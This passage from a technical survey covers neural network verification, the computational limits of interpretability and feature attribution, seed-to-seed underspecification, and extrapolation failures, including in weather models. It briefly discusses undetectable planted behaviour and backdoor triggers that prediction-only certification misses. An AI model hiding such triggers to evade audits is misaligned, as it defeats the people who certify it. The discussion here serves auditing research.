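Making the first network wider raised its ordinary accuracy to 85.4% but lowered its proven accuracy to 60.3%. We don't know which network is more robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images for the wider one and 6.6% for the narrower one. If both networks were robust on all of those images, the wider one would be slightly ahead, at 74.6% to 72.6%.

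The objection that hardness is only a worst case is therefore largely right for small networks designed to be verifiable, and for modest properties. It applies less to a network that someone else trained for accuracy alone, and least to one whose developer wanted to hide something in it. Cryptographic results show that detecting some kinds of planted behaviour can be computationally infeasible.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

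Someone who understands how a network works can sometimes prove things about it that are hard for a general-purpose verifier to prove. The sawtooth network discussed earlier chains twenty copies of a hat function. On the interval from 0 to 1, each copy computes 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½). Suppose we want to prove that the final output stays between 0 and 1.

Checking the linear pieces one at a time takes 1,048,576 cases. Interval bounds take one pass, but their width roughly doubles with each copy of the hat, and they end at [−2,097,150, 1,048,576]. A person who notices that the hat repeats can write the proof in a few lines, because the hat maps every number between 0 and 1 to a number between 0 and 1, so twenty hats in a row do the same.

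Trained networks rarely have such a regular structure. Suppose each copy differed from the exact hat by up to one millionth. Each later copy can double an error, so after twenty copies the output might differ from the ideal sawtooth by as much as 1.05, more than the sawtooth's whole range. A short proof that treats the deviations as unknown noise can no longer establish any particular output. A proof that uses the actual weights can, but it may again have to cover a million cases.

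Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied this trade-off in small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Running such a model on every possible input proves its exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Proofs that used an account of how the weights find the largest number were shorter, but they guaranteed a lower accuracy. The bounds were tighter when the account matched the model more faithfully. A major obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure added up. Such proofs are a demanding test of an explanation, because a mistaken account cannot produce a valid proof of high accuracy. But people have to find the account first, and the models in this study were tiny.

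### Searching for a circuit

One way to look for such an account is to find a small circuit that reproduces the behaviour. A network with 1,000 components has 2^1000 possible subsets, too many to try. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of this search are intractable, and looked for weaker goals that are still useful.

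Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the possible goals with a toy network that has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1. Six components compute B, A, A, A⊕B, A⊕B and 0, where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is 1". Combining all six with the same operation gives B, since the other terms cancel. Several circuits reproduce this output exactly, and they meet different standards of smallness:

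| Standard | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | First five components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | First three |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | Second and fourth |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | First alone |

The first three components compute B ⊕ A ⊕ A. Removing either A breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves B, which is correct. A researcher who tested one component at a time would conclude that all three were necessary.

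Adolfi and colleagues introduced the quasi-minimal standard, which takes few checks to meet. If we remove the components in a fixed order, the circuit works at the start and fails by the end, so some single removal must break it. Binary search finds such a removal in about ten checks for 1,000 components. Finding a locally minimal circuit can take a number of checks that grows with the square of the number of components, or up to about a million here. Each check is quick if it only compares outputs on a list of examples. It becomes a verification problem if the circuit has to match the network throughout a continuous region, as in the small vision models that Hadad and colleagues certified.

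### Searching for the inputs that matter

An explanation can also be a set of input features rather than internal components. A *sufficient reason* is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A *contrastive reason* is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction. The smallest such sets are usually the most informative and the hardest to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) recounts a result by Barceló and colleagues (2020), who showed that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a prediction is NP-hard even for decision trees, which people usually consider readable. It is harder still for neural networks, because checking each candidate set is itself a verification problem. Finding the smallest contrastive reason is easy for decision trees but NP-hard for neural networks.

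A *global* sufficient reason is a set of features that has to work for every input. In 2024 Bassan and co-authors showed that exactly one such set is irreducible, meaning that nothing can be removed from it. It consists of every feature that ever affects the output, which for many models would be nearly all of them.

Bassan and colleagues therefore study a looser version, which requires the prediction to stay the same with at least a chosen probability. The global version averages this probability over inputs. With this definition, some global explanations are easier to compute than local ones.

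A search that removes features one at a time can miss the smallest set that is enough to explain a model's answer. Suppose a model has two independent features, each equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9, and answers "yes" if both are 7 or neither is. For the input (7, 7), the answer is "yes". If we fix neither feature, a random input also gives "yes" 82% of the time. Fixing one feature at 7 lowers this to 10%, and fixing both raises it to 100%. If the target is at least 80%, we don't need to fix either feature. But a search that starts with both fixed would keep both, because freeing either one lowers the rate to 10%.

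Averaging over all inputs removes the dip. The average probability that a random input receives the same answer as the original is 70% with no feature fixed, 82% with one and 100% with both. Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing another feature never lowers the global average, for any model and any distribution of inputs. Removing one feature at a time therefore always ends at an irreducible set.

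How much time this takes depends on the model and on the distribution:

| Goal | Models | Distribution of inputs | One prediction | Average over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible sufficient reason | Decision trees | Independent features | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Irreducible sufficient or contrastive reason | Neural networks, tree ensembles | A finite dataset | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
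| Smallest contrastive reason | Neural networks, tree ensembles | A finite dataset with independent features | No bounded approximation | Within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size |

The entry "no bounded approximation" means that no fast method can guarantee a set within any fixed multiple of the smallest size, unless every NP problem has a fast solution. This holds even when the dataset contains a single example. A similar gap exists for the smallest sufficient reasons, with a weaker guarantee on the global side.

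"Global" means something different here than in verification. For neural networks, the fast results apply to an average over a finite dataset, which a computer can calculate by running the model on every example. Katz and colleagues' global robustness covers every possible input and is harder to prove than local robustness. A set of features that Bassan and colleagues' method finds quickly could still fail on inputs outside the dataset, including every input in a region the dataset misses.

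## Theorems on what explanations of single predictions reveal

A loan applicant rejected by a lender's model usually cares more about why the model rejected them than about the rest of its mapping. A *local explanation* states why a model gave its output for one input. The smallest sufficient reasons discussed earlier are local explanations, but they often take too long to compute. The methods in common use need less computation, at least when approximated, and work on any trained model. Theorems published since 2022 show that people can learn surprisingly little from these methods about a complex model.

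### Four ways to explain a refusal

Suppose a model multiplies an applicant's income a by their savings b, both on a scale from 0 to 4, and approves anyone whose score f(a, b) = ab is at least 9. Income and savings are independent and spread evenly over the scale. An applicant with a = 3 and b = 2 scores 6, so the model refuses the loan.

A *gradient explanation* lists the slope of the output along each feature:

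∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d)

For this applicant, the slopes are 2 for income and 3 for savings, so a small rise in savings raises the score by three times that amount.

*SHAP* divides the difference between the model's output and its average output among the features. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in a set S keep the applicant's values and the rest vary at random. The score of feature j is

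Φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out j. The weights average the feature's effect over every order in which one could fix the features. Here the average output is 4. Fixing income at 3 raises it to 6, fixing savings at 2 leaves it at 4, and fixing both gives 6. Income therefore gets a score of 2 and savings gets 0.

Savings has the steeper slope but a SHAP score of zero, and both figures are correct. The applicant's savings are average, so they don't account for any of the gap between the applicant's score and the average score, even though saving more would help.

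An *anchor* is a rule that the applicant satisfies and for which the model gives the same decision to most applicants who satisfy it. The rule "savings of at most 2" covers half of all applicants, and the model refuses every one of them because 4 × 2 is only 8. The rule "savings of at most 3" covers three quarters of applicants, and the model refuses about 97% of them.

A *counterfactual explanation* is an input that gets a different decision, such as the same applicant with savings of 3. A *weak* counterfactual can be any such input, while a *strong* one must be the nearest to the original. Here the nearest approved applicant is at about (3.46, 2.60), a distance of 0.76, so the model refuses everyone closer to the original applicant than that. Practical software searches for a nearby counterfactual but doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest.

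*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including the gradient and a common version of SHAP, all approximate the model with a simpler function near the input. They differ in how they define "near" and how they measure the error.

### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study what an explanation tells someone who already has the model's prediction for an input. Given what this person knows about the model, it could be any function in some class. The prediction rules out every function with a different output at that input, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if the functions that share both the prediction and the explanation form a less complex class than those that share the prediction alone.

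They measure the complexity of a class of functions by its *Rademacher complexity*, which is how well the class can fit random labels. We draw n inputs at random, label each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and find the function in the class whose outputs best match the labels. The match is the average of label times output, and the complexity is the average best match over many draws. A single function scores zero, because each label is equally likely to have the same sign as the function's output or the opposite sign. If outputs must lie between −1 and 1, a class that can fit any labels scores 1. The constant functions in that range score ½ on two inputs, because the best match is 1 when the two labels are the same and zero when they differ.

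This definition excludes some explanations that pass other tests. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful, but it rules nothing out. A decision tree sorts inputs by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Knowing the gradient rules out only trees with a threshold exactly at the applicant's values, and the remaining trees can fit random labels just as well as before.

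Günther and colleagues prove the following results, all of which assume that the method computes its explanation exactly:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function with limited outputs, any such polynomial, or a linear function with tiny wiggles | Slope and curvature have known limits, or a polynomial's degree and coefficients do |
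| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one feature each | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | Always, for trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the slope does and the recipient also gets the counterfactual's score |
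| Strong counterfactual | – | Always, for all the classes in the row above |

A function's prediction and gradient at one input don't determine its predictions elsewhere. For example, x and x + A·x² both have the value 0 and the slope 1 at x = 0, so they share the prediction and the explanation there. At x = 1 they differ by A, which could be any number. The general proof takes the function that best fits the random labels and changes it only in a tiny neighbourhood of the explained input, so that its slope at that input matches the explanation. The labelled inputs almost surely lie outside that neighbourhood, so the function fits their labels as well as before.

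A limit on curvature prevents this. If the slope changes by at most K per unit of distance, the straight line through the explained point is off by at most K·t²/2 at distance t. The curvature of x + A·x² is 2A, so the bound at t = 1 is exactly A. If we accept an error of at most 0.01, we can trust the line up to a distance of 0.1 when K is 2, but only up to 0.001 when K is 20,000. A limit on the slope alone isn't enough, because the slope could still change abruptly right next to the input. In a ReLU network, the slope changes abruptly at every boundary between linear pieces, so no finite K applies to the whole network.

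The result for SHAP is more surprising because SHAP uses the model's outputs far from the explained input. Its scores, however, depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. With continuous features, a random sample almost surely contains no such inputs. A deep enough tree can therefore isolate each sampled input in a tiny box and give it any label without changing the average or the SHAP scores. The same argument works for a sum of one-feature functions, where SHAP correctly recovers each feature's contribution and people usually consider it a success.

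SHAP also runs the model on combinations of features that may never occur. If income and savings were always equal, the usual version would still run it on applicants with a high income and no savings. Günther and colleagues give an example of this kind in which changing the model's outputs only for the impossible applicants changes the SHAP scores of real applicants, but not the decisions about them.

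These negative results are about what the recipient can assume, so they don't show that a particular trained network is erratic. If training reliably produced smooth functions, and their curvature had a known limit, gradients would be informative. The positive results are also weaker than they may look, because any reduction in complexity counts, however small. A gradient is "informative" even when K is 20,000. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that a practical standard would have to measure how much information an explanation carries.

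### Attributions that do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that using feature scores to answer a specific question about a model's behaviour can be no better than random guessing. The theorem applies to methods that are *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and *linear*, meaning that the scores for a sum of functions are the sums of each function's scores. SHAP satisfies both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a reference input. The models must also come from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

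A model with one feature, spread evenly between −1 and 1, shows how this happens. The feature's SHAP score at x is the model's output at x minus its average output. For both g(x) = x and g(x) = −x, the score at x = 0 is zero. Someone using only this score to decide whether raising the feature raises the output must give the same answer for both models and will be wrong about one of them, which is no better than guessing at random. The gradient, which isn't complete, answers the question, but only for very small changes.

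Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding on the question first and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than more elaborate attribution methods. In the loan example, this means trying several realistic increases in savings and checking whether the model approves the loan for any of them.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result, showing that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also shows that scores for groups of features can succeed in such cases. Amoukou and Brunel found in *Regional Explanations* (2025) that SHAP-style scores and LIME, which fits a simple model to outputs near the input, cannot reliably detect locally important features, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. The zero score for savings is a small example of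 such a failure.

### Linear maps that are exact at one input

A ReLU network's own structure provides an exact explanation of its output at a chosen input. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) describes ReLU networks without biases, where multiplying an input by the matrix of slopes at that input reproduces the network's output to within rounding error. Each input can have a different matrix, so the method replaces one nonlinear network with a large collection of linear models.

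With biases, each linear formula gains a constant, as in the three-unit hat network h from the first section. At x = 0.9, the network's exact formula is x. At 1.5 that formula gives 1.5, while the network outputs 0.5. The formula doesn't show that it stops working at 1, so its user also needs to know how far the linear piece extends. Leaving out the biases can limit what a network can compute. A network with one input and no biases can bend only at zero, so it can't produce the hat. Arcadia Science reports no loss of performance from this restriction in its own work.

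*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with a reconstruction error of about one millionth of the output's spread. These models are not piecewise linear, so the method holds some of their internal quantities fixed at their values for the chosen input. For example, fixing one factor of x·x at x = 3 leaves 3x. This gives exactly 9 at x = 3, but 9.3 at x = 3.1, where the true value is 9.61 and the tangent line gives 9.6. A map made this way can therefore reproduce the original output and still predict the effect of a small change less accurately than the gradient does.

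Many such maps together can reveal more than a single one. Arcadia Science trained networks on simulated genetic data with known gene effects and recovered those effects by averaging the maps over the test set. To see how pairs of genes interact, the team averaged over combinations of their variants. Suppose a trait equals p·x₁ + q·x₂ + r·x₁x₂, where each x is −1 or 1. The slope along x₁ is p + r·x₂, so it is p + r when x₂ = 1 and p − r when x₂ = −1. The average of these two slopes is p, and half their difference is r. This works because the inputs cover the possible combinations and the relation has a simple form. The negative theorems don't assume this kind of prior knowledge.

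### Two models with the same test results

Despite the limits of explanations, testing only a model's predictions is not enough to detect some failures, as Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. Their theorem covers every measure that depends only on the inputs, correct labels and model outputs in the certification data, such as accuracy and calibration (how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies).

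The proof adds an input v that is always zero in the certification data. It compares two models that differ only in that one ignores v and the other gives it a weight W. The models produce the same outputs on all the certification data, so every such measure is the same for both. But their slopes along v differ by W, and if v becomes 1 after deployment, a large enough W changes the second model's predictions. In a constructed example, the two models then had accuracies of 0.82 and 0.41. In practice, v might be the trigger for a planted backdoor, or a sensor channel that becomes active only under stress. A second theorem extends the result to inputs that are almost always zero, for which the measures differ slightly.

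The theorem shows that such pairs of models exist, but not that they are common. It doesn't cover monitors that observe inputs after deployment. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that customers who can reach a model only through a vendor's interface cannot certify it against these failures within the theorem's limits. But an auditor who may choose the queries isn't restricted to the certification data, and two queries that differ only in v would reveal W if the interface returns the raw score.

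Checking slopes can also miss a failure. If the second model adds 2W·ReLU(v − ½) instead of W·v, its output still changes by W at v = 1, but its slope along v is zero at every certification input, so a gradient check on those inputs would pass it. The theorem shows that detecting this class of failures requires evidence about the model's mechanism, and the modified example shows that gradients may not be enough.

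### When local truth is enough

People who use local explanations can object that they never wanted to reconstruct the model. A refused applicant needs a way to get approved, and a developer needs to know where to look for faults. Günther and colleagues raise this objection and reply that the model's behaviour at other inputs matters because the methods probe it there to produce an explanation. They add that we can judge a method only by comparing its explanations across inputs.

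The objection still holds for claims that one input can settle. If the slope along an applicant's ID number is not zero, the model uses the ID number, and the developer has found a fault, however complex the rest of the function is. A slope of zero wouldn't show that the model ignores the ID number, because it might matter for the next applicant. One query can also confirm a weak counterfactual, which is a true statement about one point. But an applicant who hears that savings of 3 would be enough may come back with savings of 3.2 and a slightly different income. If nothing limits how erratic the model is, the lender's statement doesn't cover that application.

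A lender could fix this by stating the region in which the explanation applies. Günther and colleagues prove that, for functions with limited slope, a gradient is informative if it comes with a radius and a guarantee on how fast the gradient can change within it. Anchors without exceptions and strong counterfactuals already include a region in which the decision stays the same. But establishing such a guarantee is a verification problem, with the difficulties described earlier. Amoukou and Brunel instead divide the input space into regions where similar features matter, then calculate importance within each region.

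Recipients may also doubt that the lender's explanations are honest. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves bounds on how many queries an auditor, or a group of users who pool the decisions and explanations they received, would need to check them for consistency. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act establishes a right to explanation, and Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local methods could satisfy it without additional information.

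### Building a model that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that we should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere would make the original unnecessary, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recounts Rudin's proposal that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. According to that work, the rule would probably leave few opaque models in such uses, if any.

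The theorems on local explanations support part of this argument. SHAP is informative about a decision tree of depth three, which a person could simply read. But a function with limited curvature can still be far too complicated to read. Günther and colleagues point to accurate image classifiers with low curvature, whose gradients could be informative even though nobody could follow the whole calculation.

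How widely Rudin's rule applies depends on whether accurate interpretable models exist, which varies by task. For a risk score based on a few recorded facts about a person, it is reasonable to expect such a model and to require the developer to look for it. For recognising objects in photographs, Lillicrap and Kording's conjecture suggests that any short description would leave out much of what the network needs. The burden of proof matters a great deal in the cases between these, because a developer's failure to find an interpretable model doesn't prove that none exists.

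## Experiments that train on part of the input range and test outside it

The theorems so far concern what a network could do on unchecked inputs, and most don't establish what it does there after ordinary training. Researchers can investigate this by leaving part of the input range out of the training data and then measuring the network's error on that part, where they know the right answers.

### Straight lines beyond the data

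A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so a straight line through its input space eventually enters a piece it never leaves. From there on, the output changes at a constant rate. That final piece could begin far outside the training range, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that in practice the network becomes almost linear as soon as inputs leave that range. They trained networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions along rays from the origin, outside the training range. The lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in every case.

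They also proved a version of this for two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps, where gradient descent becomes equivalent to a simpler kind of regression. Along the points tv in any direction v, the network's slope approaches a constant as t grows, and comes within any small ε of that constant once t reaches the order of 1/ε. In their experiments, deeper networks of ordinary width behaved the same way.

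Suppose a network fits x² perfectly between −1 and 1, then continues from x = 1 in a straight line with slope 2, the slope of x² at that point. At x = 3 it returns 5 instead of 9, and at x = 10 it returns 19 instead of 100. A straight line also can't follow a periodic target such as a cosine, because it either stays flat while the cosine rises and falls or eventually leaves the cosine's range. Xu and colleagues measured large errors for quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. With suitable settings, their networks did extrapolate the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which bends at zero but is linear along every ray from the origin.

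A network can extrapolate even a linear function incorrectly if the training examples lie in too few directions. The functions x and ReLU(x) are identical for every positive x, so positive examples cannot distinguish them, but at x = −5 the first gives −5 and the second gives 0. Xu and colleagues proved that, in the same limit, the network converges to the correct linear function everywhere if the training region extends in every direction from the origin. When they restricted some inputs to one sign, or held one input constant, the errors outside the training region were much larger. They suggest that the same kind of gap explains some failures on photographs, for example when the training set shows camels in deserts but none on grass.

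### Building the nonlinear part in

The remedy is to put the nonlinear step into the architecture or the input, so that the network only has to learn a linear function. A network that receives x² as an input can learn the quadratic target by copying that input. The choice of activation function can have a similar effect. Tanh networks extrapolated tanh targets if the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks, with one hidden layer of squaring units, extrapolated quadratics, but four-layer networks of squaring units failed to because squaring a square produces higher powers.

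A more useful example is finding the shortest route through a graph, a set of points joined by edges of known length. The shortest distance to a point u satisfies

d(u) = min over neighbours v of [ d(v) + length(v, u) ]

and a standard algorithm finds all the distances by applying this rule repeatedly. A graph neural network has the same structure, because it repeatedly updates each point from its neighbours. If its designers build in the minimum, the trained part only needs to learn an addition. Xu and colleagues found that such networks also worked on graphs with sizes, shapes and edge lengths absent from training, while the more common design, which sums over neighbours, did not. Precomputing the nonlinear part of the gravitational force helped in the same way when the task was to predict moving bodies.

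Building in the right operation made much less difference within the training range, so it would be hard to tell from an ordinary test score which design extrapolates. The training graphs also have to be varied enough. A network designed to find the largest number of edges meeting at any one point did worse on new graphs if every point in its training graphs had the same number of edges.

These are real cases of generalization beyond the training region, but they depended on someone knowing which operation the task required. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the operation takes expertise or an extensive search. Similarly, 286 samples were enough in the earlier cubic polynomial example only because we already knew the degree.

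### Networks that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

The error is predictable when a network continues in a straight line, but in other cases the outcome depends on chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. These models may behave differently on other data, and the procedure provides no basis for choosing among them.

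Underspecification differs from a fault in the data. In one earlier study, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a network relied heavily on the ink. Any model that predicts as well as possible from such photographs has to use the marks, so retraining wouldn't help. With underspecification, some of the equally good models would work well after deployment, and retraining might produce one of them.

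D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with the standard model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs fit early case counts equally well. But infections peak at about 30% of the population with the first pair and under 5% with the second. When they fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the starting value they chose for D.

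To look for the same effect in image recognition, they trained 50 copies of the classifier ResNet-50 on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across copies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
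| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The copies' accuracy varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones. A larger classifier, pre-trained on 300 million images, was more accurate on every test, but its copies still varied about twenty times as much when the contrast changed. The copies had fairly similar accuracy under changes in brightness and unusual settings, so a large drop in accuracy doesn't always come with large variation between copies.

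D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from training. The copies differed more on these photographs than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of photographs does not fully explain the increase (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities differed clearly for the new one.

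### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pre-trained weights and saw the same examples, but the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier differed. On new examples from the training source, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on 93% of the answers on average.

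McCoy and colleagues then used a test set designed to detect a shortcut. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that answers yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first will get this pair wrong. On pairs like this one, the copies scored anywhere from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would score 50%. A copy that scored 0% applied the shortcut every time. The best copies relied on it less, but 66.2% is still well below the score of a model that reliably distinguishes subjects from objects.

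According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the better and worse copies lie in separate *basins*, regions of low training error separated by regions of higher error. This suggests two distinct kinds of solution and makes it less likely that the worse copies only needed a little more training.

Differences in ordinary test scores between seeds can be partly noise from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small language task. For the smaller model, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 if the supply of test examples were unlimited, so most of the apparent difference between trained copies came from which examples the test set happened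 to contain. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the difference was real. Noise of this size could explain much of the narrow range that McCoy and colleagues found on ordinary examples, but not a range from 0% to 66%.

D'Amour and colleagues also varied the seed used for pre-training. They pre-trained five copies of a larger BERT and fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The copies differed much more in how they linked professions with gender. The correlation between these links and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

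BERT is old, and larger models trained on more text might vary less from one random seed to another. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found some support for this in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They trained copies of a model from different seeds and measured how much the copies differed in the probabilities they assigned to the next token (a word or part of a word). Early in training, the copies quickly became more alike, then moved apart. Copies of larger models slowly converged again, but copies of smaller ones never did. The copies also converged faster and more reliably on common words than on rare ones.

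Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs of small language models in *PolyPythias*, with nine seeds at each of five sizes. Training went similarly across seeds, except in a few outlying runs, but someone who has trained only one model can't tell whether it is an outlier. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that when models are close to acquiring an ability, copies trained with different seeds fall into clusters that generalize differently and use different internal mechanisms. An accurate explanation of one copy may therefore be wrong about another.

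We don't know how much of this applies to the largest current models. The biggest model in the PolyPythias set has 410 million weights, and a comparable study of a flagship model would require paying to train it many times.

### Good directions from an impossible map

Reconstructing what a model's outputs imply can also expose problems that ordinary tests miss. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan and asked for routes between new pairs of intersections. The models almost always gave valid directions. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets that don't exist, some with impossible orientations and some that would have to pass over other streets.

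*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* describes how to test, without drawing a map, whether a model has learned a street network. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the driver has the same destination, the same continuations are possible from there, so a model that has learned the network should accept the same ones after both routes. The transformers often accepted different ones, even though their individual next turns were nearly always legal.

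This inconsistency caused many routes to fail when the researchers forced a model to take a legal turn other than the one it predicted. After such a detour, the model had to continue from a sequence of turns unlike those in its training data. Models trained on random walks handled detours better than models trained on efficient routes. Random walks include many turns that efficient routes leave out, so these models had trained on more of the situations that a detour creates. The result resembles Xu and colleagues' finding that a network needs examples in many directions, although the taxi study doesn't establish that the cause is the same.

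### Weather models without the strongest storms

AI weather models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. They are now among the best forecasting systems, so it matters how they handle events more extreme than any in their training data.

In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested this by removing every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above from the training data of the weather model FourCastNet. The resulting model forecast global weather about as well as a version trained on all the data, but it could not forecast Category 5 storms, the strongest kind. According to *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), they concluded that such models cannot extrapolate from weaker events.

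When Sun and colleagues removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific, the model did show some skill with Category 5 storms in that basin. This suggests that it had used what it learned from strong storms elsewhere. It could instead have learned separate rules for each ocean, because it receives the whole globe as input.

In their 2026 follow-up, Sun and colleagues examined the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 with far more rain than the training data contained for that region. One AI model, GraphCast, forecast it several days ahead. They attribute this to *translocation*, meaning that the model had learned from similar storms elsewhere, and found no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai.

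Zhang and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2026 from a global study of record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Three AI models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors grew as the margin over the old record increased. The researchers compared the AI models with a leading physics-based model and interpreted the errors as a structural limit on extrapolation.

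Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, dispute that interpretation. Each of the three models produces a single forecast, and training to minimise squared error makes a model predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 °C and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 38 °C or 42 °C, so the ideal forecast is the average, 40 °C. On the days that break the record, that forecast is always 2 °C too low, even though it is the correct average. Underestimates that grow with the margin can therefore appear even in a model that extrapolates perfectly.

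As a fairer test, they propose checking whether a forecast gives record-breaking weather a suitable probability. They compared four AI systems that produce a range of possible outcomes with the leading physics-based ensemble, using forecasts for land areas in 2022 made two to ten days ahead. The local records came from 1979 to 2021. The scores included every day, whether or not a record was broken, so they penalised false alarms as well as missed records. The AI systems did better for heat and cold at almost every lead time and record-breaking margin. For heat, their advantage grew with the margin, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted extreme records too often. For wind, their advantage shrank at larger margins and longer lead times.

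This is good evidence against a general failure beyond historical records, but it doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' experiment. Van Velthoven and colleagues define a record separately for each place and calendar month. Weather that breaks the May record in one place may be ordinary there in July, or ordinary a few hundred kilometres away, so the training data can include plenty of similar weather. Sun and colleagues removed the strongest storms anywhere on the planet from the training data. The systems also had different training periods, and one had trained on data up to the end of 2021. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single forecasts from 2020, the ranking of models could reverse depending on which of two reconstructions of the weather they treated as the truth.

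Evidence on actual cyclones is also mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models outperformed the physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than they did globally. But their training data included strong cyclones, so the result doesn't show how they would perform without them. An older model, Pangu-Weather, predicted cyclone paths better overall than physics-based models between 2020 and 2024. But *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that it did poorly on paths with a sudden turn, which are rare in the historical record. Typhoon Khanun's path in 2023 was one example.

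### Whether "outside" means anything for images

The Dubai storm was outside the training region by local standards but possibly inside it by global ones. For photographs the boundary is even less clear. When inputs have hundreds of dimensions, almost no new input falls inside the convex hull of the training examples (described in the first section). Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued from this in 2021 that networks always extrapolate rather than interpolate between training examples. They found that new inputs also fall outside the hull when the pixels are replaced with a network's internal activations.

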